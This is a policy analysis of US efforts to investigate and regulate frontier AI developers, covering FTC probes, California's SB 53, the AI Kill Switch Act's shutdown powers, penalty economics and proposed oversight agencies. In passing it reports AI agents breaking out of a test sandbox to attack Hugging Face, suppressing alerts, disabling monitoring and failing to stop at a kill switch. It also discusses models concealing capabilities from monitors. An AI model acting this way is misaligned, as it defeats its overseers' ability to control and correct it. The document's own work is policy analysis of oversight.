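Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, used this argument against the FTC. In 2023 it reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, was placing major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Sullum (2026) reports in *The FTC's Probe of Media Matters for America Is a Blatant Assault* that the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations of the group, and that federal courts blocked them. In May 2025 the FTC demanded the group's financial records and sensitive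 journalistic material. After Media Matters sued, the agency said it was investigating possibly illegal advertiser boycotts.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August. She found that the FTC had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus", according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). The FTC appealed, then settled in May 2026, shortly after a hearing that went badly for it. Koenig reported in *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* (2026) that the FTC withdrew the demand and promised never to issue a similar one to the group. Because of the settlement, the appeals court never issued a final ruling on whether the investigation was retaliation.

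The case also raised the question of when a target can go to court. The FTC argued that Media Matters should have used the agency's own procedure and waited for the FTC to seek enforcement, but Sooknanan heard the case anyway. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks D.C. Circuit to Affirm that Courts Can Hear Constitutional Cases* (2026) argues that the agency might never seek enforcement, which would leave the target under threat and unable to get before a judge. An AI developer that suspected retaliation could also ask a court to hear its case without waiting for enforcement.

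OpenAI or Anthropic would find it much harder to win. While describing the agency's AI investigation, a senior FTC official accused the Democrats of wanting to "destroy this technology", according to Townhall. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House task force that promotes the industry (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force's aims). Both facts are reasons to doubt the agency's independence, but neither is evidence of hostility to either company's speech, and the FTC could point to real break-ins that any consumer protection agency might have investigated. A demand for drafts of an executive's essays criticising the president would be much stronger evidence of such hostility.

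Courts can stop an abusive investigation, but this can take months. Media Matters waited about three months for an injunction and a year for the settlement. Losing one case also does not stop an agency from acting elsewhere. Techdirt reported that the FTC sued a transgender health non-profit in June 2026, a month after a federal court had called the agency's investigation of the group unconstitutional.

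### The House inquiry into AI and censorship

Companies have less protection against Congress, because they usually cannot sue to block a committee's subpoena. In February 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, over foreign governments' rules on online speech. In March he wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for their communications with the Biden administration, which he suspected of pressing them to make their AI models censor lawful speech.

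No court appears to have ruled on these demands, and any subpoenas still outstanding will lapse on 3 January 2027. Jordan did get results from a related subpoena to Alphabet. In September 2025 the company told him that Biden officials had pressed it to remove posts about COVID-19, and that YouTube would let back creators it had banned under rules it had since dropped.

Congress can properly investigate official pressure on what AI models may say, and a committee could write a law about it. But a chairman who demands records about a model's answers also pressures the company to change those answers. A judge would rarely look behind the stated purpose to ask whether the chairman wanted to write a law or to change the answers.

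Restraint therefore has to come mostly from inside Congress. Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, made their request jointly, so OpenAI could not easily dismiss it as partisan. By contrast, no Democrat signed Jordan's letters, and only Democrats signed Greg Casar's. Publishing the scope of an inquiry also helps if the scope is narrow. If a committee says it is investigating one break-in, outsiders can check whether its later demands stay within that scope. The FTC's ten-year resolution on AI is too broad to restrain the agency much.

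### Delay and competition with China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help China catch up. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's comparison best fits a system in which developers wait for permission, whereas a developer under investigation can keep training and selling models unless a court or another authority orders it to stop.

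The people who worry most about the race often prefer investigations to new rules. Trump has said the Justice Department and other agencies "will rein things in if we have to", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The FTC official who spoke of winning the race was announcing an investigation. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, goes further, saying Congress can add guardrails without harming America's position, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

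If answering a large demand in an inquiry took 60 lawyers and document reviewers 1,000 hours each, at an average of $700 an hour, the bill would be $42 million. If 30 employees also worked on it full-time for three months, the company would lose seven and a half person-years of work. These numbers are illustrative, but Anthropic, which had just made the largest initial share offering in history, could afford even several times as much.

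Losing staff time could hurt a developer more than the legal bill. The few people who understand its test systems well enough to explain them also have to repair them. OpenAI has had to deal with the FTC, members of Congress, several states and the European Commission at once. Investigators could reduce the burden by sharing records and agreeing on one set of questions.

A halt in development sets a developer back far more, and so far developers have done this voluntarily. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and stopped training its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than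 a few months apart. He also wants the government to be able to halt development of a dangerous model.

Investigations may have contributed to these delays, since releasing a model with known faults is riskier while a regulator is watching. But a delay at one company mainly helps its American rivals. China would gain on the United States only if the other leading American developers also slowed down, or if the delayed company was well ahead of them.

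### Secrets in investigators' files

An investigation could also help China or criminals if its files leaked. Break-in logs record attack methods, and a developer's internal reports may describe flaws it has not yet fixed. Government computers are not always secure. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment records, disclosed that hackers had taken data on more than 21 million people, a theft US officials blamed on China.

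Several protections for confidential information already exist. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for agency employees to disclose a company's secrets without authorisation. In a lawsuit, a judge can order both sides to keep documents sealed. Committees can take evidence in closed session or have staff read documents in a secure room without making copies.

Confidentiality is weakest in Congress. The Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in debate, so a senator could read a company's secrets into the record. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The secrecy of any files that Congress gets from the FTC depends largely on the committee's rules and the members' discretion.

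Investigators can lower the risk by collecting less. To find out why a sandbox failed, they rarely need a copy of the model's weights, which are the most valuable thing a thief could take. If they need to test the model, the developer can run it on its own computers while they watch. They can also inspect the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises and delay publishing a flaw until the developer has fixed it.

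## How rules that follow an investigation can fail

An inquiry can establish exactly what a company did and still lead to a rule that doesn't work. California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Critics expect the investigations of 2026 to produce more laws like SB 53.

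For a safety rule to work, officials have to be able to do six things:

1. identify which companies and models the rule covers;
2. state a duty that someone can check;
3. find out when a company breaks it;
4. prove the breach;
5. impose a penalty that matters to the company;
6. update the rule as the technology changes.

Officials usually can't make up for failing at one step by doing better at another. For example, even a large fine is useless if nobody learns of the breach.

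### Deciding whom the rule covers

Most proposals identify frontier developers by training compute, because a company can measure it and estimate it before training starts. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, sets its thresholds in dollars instead. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

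Both thresholds measure what went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what it can do. Developers can also make a model more capable by improving their training methods, by training it on a stronger model's answers, or by letting it reason for longer about each problem. Suppose a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026, and better methods halve the number of operations needed each year. In 2028 another developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and that model would fall below the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold.

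A threshold in dollars drifts even faster, because computing also gets cheaper. If the price of an hour on an AI chip fell from $4 to $2, a developer could do twice as much training before reaching $100 million.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also relies on a compute threshold. Lowering the threshold would subject many harmless models to the law. It would probably be better to add a test of what a model can do, although the state would need people able to run it.

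The Kill Switch Act also would not apply to a company that built a powerful model purely for its own use, because it covers only companies that offer their technology to others.

### Stating a duty that someone can check

On 3 September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator had set rules. They published a summary, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text.

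In that summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also includes AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level and AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

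This definition would be hard to apply. The summary doesn't specify whether a model has to match an average adult or a leading specialist, or at how many tasks. The best models already match most people at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics, so a broad reading of the ban would cover products now on sale, while a narrow one would cover nothing until a model could do almost everything people can. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which is a stricter test than matching it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders calls for global ban on AI superintelligence* describes the word "superintelligence" as "nebulous". The vagueness matters more than it would in a civil law, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if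 ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

Evaluators also cannot safely test directly whether a model could overthrow a government. They can test for some of the other behaviour Sanders and Casar mention, such as evading a shutdown command or attacking outside systems without permission. The full bill would be much easier to enforce if it banned models that fail specified tests of this kind.

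The ban would have little force abroad. The United States can prosecute companies and people within its jurisdiction, but for everyone else Sanders and Casar rely on international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. Export controls can slow foreign developers by denying them chips, but according to Jensen Huang's testimony, American chips have reached China anyway. Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, these are quickly catching up with the most advanced American models. Without China's agreement, the ban would mainly stop American developers. Even if China agreed, inspectors would have a harder job than they do with nuclear weapons, because a data centre training a banned model looks much like one doing permitted work.

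SB 53 avoids the problem of defining superintelligence by letting each developer write its own safety framework. A large developer that doesn't follow its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the framework calls for protections at that level against deception and sabotage by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the extra protections applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range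 autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but a developer that writes its own obligations has little reason to make them clear, since a judge will hesitate to fine it for breaking an ambiguous one. As of early December, California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53. When its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he relied on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

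### Finding out about a breach

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents that count involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceptively getting round its developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside testing and significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

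The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and injured nobody. Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency services office, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The state might have argued that SB 53's exclusion did not apply, because it covers evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Officials would still have had to show that the attack demonstrated a significantly higher risk of catastrophe.

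At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A developer that reports nothing may have had no serious incidents or may have broken the law. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the state depends on whistleblowers to find out which is true. The public will find it even harder to judge, because the state will publish only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027 (Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

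Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to pay for a yearly independent audit of its racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers, checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Those figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, which applies only to software that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. Employers decide whether their own software does. Two companies could use the same software and only one be covered, depending on how much weight each gave its scores. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to obey it. The study calls this "null compliance". Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, called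 the law "absolutely toothless" because employers had so much discretion, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff.

City officials were not much better placed, because the law gave them no power to investigate on their own initiative. They depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. The few published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all of them reported results above the level at which American regulators start to suspect discrimination, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish.

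In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The city's consumer agency had examined audits posted by 32 companies and flagged one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), advised employers not to assume that an existing audit was good enough.

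Frontier AI would be easier to supervise in one respect, because there are only a handful of developers and they are already known. But a regulator that relied on complaints and could not inspect a company would have the same trouble as New York's, because outsiders can't see a developer's internal tests.

### Proving a breach, and verifying a shutdown

Lieu and Moran want officials to be able to act quickly when a model is out of control. Under their bill the homeland security secretary, working through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

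- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the model hides a capability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it;
- the developer or operator loses control of it.

The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would then check the shutdown through an audit, the company's records, an inspection or other forensic work.

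They could easily verify the public part, because anyone can send a question to a chatbot and see whether it answers. If the company brought the same model back under another name, testers could compare its answers with its earlier answers.

It would be much harder to verify that nobody was running the model inside the company. A model's weights are files that staff can copy to any suitable computers. The bill even requires the company to keep the weights, since investigators would need them. An inspector could see that a data centre was busy but would need the company's records to know which model was running.

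The records might also be wrong without anyone at the company lying. According to Bonta's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that an OpenAI agent failed to stop when staff activated a kill switch. Officials would therefore need evidence that the model could not alter, such as records from separate network equipment, or inspectors who could watch staff disconnect the machines. For an open-weight model, a shutdown order could stop the developer's own service but not the copies that other people had downloaded.

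Officials could also struggle to prove that an incident had occurred. FindLaw asks how anyone would know that a model had become good at concealing its capabilities. The monitoring would catch clumsy attempts at concealment, but a successful one might leave the secretary nothing to act on.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That could exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which Lieu cited when he introduced the bill on 23 July. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, so its drafters could not have had the attack in mind. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its test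 fell into that category. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a model affects anyone outside the test.

A shutdown order would also cut off hospitals and companies in other countries that use American models. By July, other governments were already wary of Washington's apparent control over these models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill directs officials to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but it does not specify whose. The House sent the bill to committee, and there appears to be no public record of a vote on it.

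California's lawsuit shows how hard it can be to prove even an ordinary breach. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of OpenAI's incidents because the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The report by METR and Redwood Research can fill only part of that gap, because the researchers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated the attack. A court would need those facts to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

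### Imposing a penalty that matters

In economists' usual model of deterrence, a company that breaks a rule has a probability p of paying a fine F, so its expected cost is p × F. The fine deters the company only if p × F is greater than what it would gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer gains $30 million by skipping a safety test, and the fine is $100 million. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the expected fine is $50 million, so running the test makes financial sense. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is $20 million, and the developer profits by skipping the test. With that 20% chance, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to deter the developer. Officials can strengthen a rule by raising the fine or by getting better at catching violations.

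OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The table compares that figure with several fines. The fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a minimum, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and the others are maximums.

| Law or bill | Fine | Share of one day's revenue at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Under 1% |
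| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | Under 1% at the minimum |
| AI Kill Switch Act, most violations | $2 million a day | About 2% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million a day | About 18% |

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of a company's yearly turnover, equals about 11 days of revenue and grows with the company.

These percentages show whether a company could afford a fine, but not whether the fine would deter it, which depends on what the company would gain by breaking the rule. If officials ordered OpenAI to shut down a model that brings in $60 million a day, most customers would switch to one of its older models. Obeying might therefore reduce its sales by only $15 million a day, while saving $3 million in computing costs, so it would gain $12 million a day by defying the order. A fine of $20 million a day would deter it if the chance of having to pay was above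 60%, which it probably would be, since everyone could see that the model was still on sale.

The gain from a violation can also be much larger than the revenue. A secret model used for research earns nothing directly, but a month's lead over competitors might be worth $1 billion to its developer. Thirty days of fines at $20 million a day come to $600 million, so the violation would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be fined. The threat of prison might deter executives more, since anyone who knowingly gave officials a false confirmation of the shutdown would commit a federal crime.

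SB 53's fine looks too small to deter a large developer by itself. If releasing a model two weeks early earned the developer an extra $2 million a day in profit, it would gain $28 million. A court would have to impose the maximum fine for 28 separate violations to cancel that gain.

The size of the penalty therefore depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the judge counted one for each of a million customers OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that produce large penalties. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on a count of individual marketing communications.

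New York's hiring law may have encouraged employers to break it. At up to $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. But an employer that publishes an audit showing bias gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. If publishing created a 5% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit, the expected cost would be $1 million, and the employer would do better to hide the audit and pay the fine. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body had offered protection to employers that published their audits.

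The calculation leaves out some things companies care about, such as reputation, government contracts and share price. It also assumes that officials will use the penalties they have. Under the Kill Switch Act, they would have to consider a company's good faith and whether it had disclosed the violation itself, so few companies would pay the maximum. Prosecutors might hesitate to use the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill because it would destroy a company with thousands of employees over a disputed definition, and that hesitation would lower p even as F rose.

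### Updating the rule

SB 53 requires the state to revisit the law every year, but the legislature still has to pass any change. On 21 August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not agents that hide their activity from the developer's staff.

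On 18 September, less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom, who had signed the law, ordered a state agency to convene experts and recommend changes within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the ideas under consideration included adding loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack to SB 53's central definition, placing an independent organisation inside each company, and having that organisation check a kill switch continually. Newsom had just signed two other laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of them.

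California had considered some of these measures before. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, but eight members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and OpenAI and other large companies opposed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can test it now. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

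The Kill Switch Act would require CISA to revise the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year. An agency can normally act faster than a legislature, but federal rules usually need public comment, and a contested rule often takes more than a year. CISA would also have to issue a binding rule on shutdown capability within 90 days, but would have 180 days to issue voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so companies might have to build the capability before they had the guidance.

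Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of advanced AI, but Congress would have to approve it. That would stop an agency from extending its own powers. It would also make any new definition depend on a legislature where even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed, as Scripps News notes.

### The case for investigating before writing the rules

Defenders of investigations reply that fact-finding is how legislators avoid such mistakes. The exclusion for testing in SB 53 seemed sensible in 2025 because developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a regulator doesn't want a report every time they succeed. The events of July showed that a test can harm people who have no part in it, and the August hearing put on record that the law did not cover such harm. Newsom's order proposed to correct that definition within six weeks of the hearing.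 This is good evidence that an inquiry can reveal an error in a law's design, though those who find it still need the votes to fix it.

Defenders also point out that voluntary promises are no easier to enforce. The developers' September accord with Trump has no penalties. According to the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, as reported by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Sanders's office says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took no meaningful steps to honour such promises. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pauses in August and September.

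A voluntary promise can cover more than the law does. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. SB 53 requires much less. But OpenAI can change its framework at any time, and its competitors never agreed to it.

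Congress could limit the damage from a badly designed rule by giving it an expiry date. If a rule on frontier testing lapsed after three years, legislators would have to review how it had worked before renewing it. The Kill Switch Act has no such date. But a useful law could also lapse because Congress is deadlocked over something else. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired in this way during the government shutdown of October 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily the following month.

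On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders to ask for binding rules. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, several AI safety groups and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that published the letter. They want the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory safety standards. They also ask for compulsory independent audits, and for Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

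If the government set the standards, a developer could no longer rely on the ambiguity of its own wording, which is the weakness the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute exposed. The letter does not propose what the standards should require, how officials would detect a breach or how large the penalties should be, so Congress could grant the request and still pass a rule that fails at a later step. The signatories' request about state laws offers some protection, because if a federal definition were as narrow as SB 53's, a state could still require developers to report the incidents it missed.

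## Proposals for a new AI oversight agency

Government safety standards for frontier models would need an agency to apply them, and no US agency can currently make a developer submit a model for testing. CAISI, the Commerce Department office that runs such tests, depends on agreements with developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left that arrangement in place. It lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licences or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

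Members of Congress who want compulsory oversight disagree about whether to create a new agency, expand CAISI, or give the job to an existing department.

### The main designs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped to put the idea of a new agency on Congress's agenda. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Legislators therefore have reason not to assume that a developer's support for a regulator will last.

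Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, proposed a bill in 2025 that would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. The department's national laboratories have experience with classified work on nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to take part in the programme and provide information about the model on request, but the model would not have to pass the tests. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

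Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a stricter bill on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new model for 30 days, or 60 if the agency extended its review, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined.

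Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants AI companies to hold a public charter, as national banks do. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, and Congress would approve any worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, does not define "AI company". Having Congress vote on individual companies would also invite each of them to lobby for its own approval.

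Other Democrats have published less detailed plans. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposes an independent AI safety agency, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would have the standards institute that houses CAISI lead a process for testing models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill would also create a federal regulator.

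On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that would let officials intervene earlier than most of these plans would. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. The government could block a model that independent testers found unsafe, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more advanced. Amodei also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) calls his outline more detailed than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI has proposed.

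Amodei wants independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of what their own staff noticed in May, so an embedded evaluator would have helped only if able to warn someone outside the company.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would receive | What it could decide or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | A new agency | Licence applications and outside audits | Grant or revoke a licence |
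| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | The Energy Department | Models for testing, and information about them | Bar a release if the developer does not take part |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI, enlarged | Incident reports and outside audits | License the auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | Incident reports, outside audits and summaries of risks from internal use | License the auditors; the commerce secretary could suspend a model |
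| Jayapal's framework, October 2026 | A new charter authority, with Congress | Quarterly safety certifications from executives | Grant or refuse a company's right to operate |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill, November 2026 | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Access to the model, test results and release plans | Require changes before release |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | The government, with independent evaluators | Risk assessments and test results | Block an unsafe model |

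### The FRONTIER Act and its June draft

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the most developed of these plans. They released a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and introduced its core in the House on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Many accounts confuse the two texts, which differ on most of the points in dispute. The draft's provisions in the table come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Trahan's office.

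| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Depends on both revenue and spending on AI |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour exception |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
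| Power to suspend a model | None | Yes, in an emergency |
| State laws displaced | Laws aimed at how companies develop AI models | Laws on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Expiry of that displacement | After three years | None |
| Money | $100 million a year authorised for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 | No appropriation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |

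Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years. Trahan's summary gives an expiry date only for the displacement of state laws.

The FRONTIER Act gives oversight to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, rather than to CAISI. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to an amendment posted by the House Science Committee (2026). If Congress passed both, the Commerce Department would have one office for testing models and another for regulating their developers, and would need to make sure the two shared their findings.

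### Duties by size of developer

The act sorts companies into three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower ones:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

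Marlow, an imaginary start-up, starts training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations some years after the act comes into force. It is already a frontier developer, even though it has no customers. Before or when it releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by acting without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or by evading control.

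Two years later Marlow has taken in $80 million and spent $1.4 billion, so it becomes a large developer. The June draft, which set a $500 million revenue threshold, would still have exempted it from most of the duties. The FRONTIER Act gives it 90 days to register with the under secretary, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would check every year whether Marlow followed its framework, and Marlow would have to publish the auditor's report with sensitive details removed. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the under secretary, Marlow would also have to provide a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

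The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review those requirements at least once a year, whereas California's SB 53 lets developers decide how demanding their frameworks are.

The under secretary could raise the act's thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

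### Licensed auditors

By its fifth year, Marlow has taken in $6 billion and spent $12 billion over the past 36 months. As a very large developer, it must now hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the under secretary. The yearly auditor checks whether Marlow keeps its promises, and the IVO judges whether those promises and Marlow's practices are good enough.

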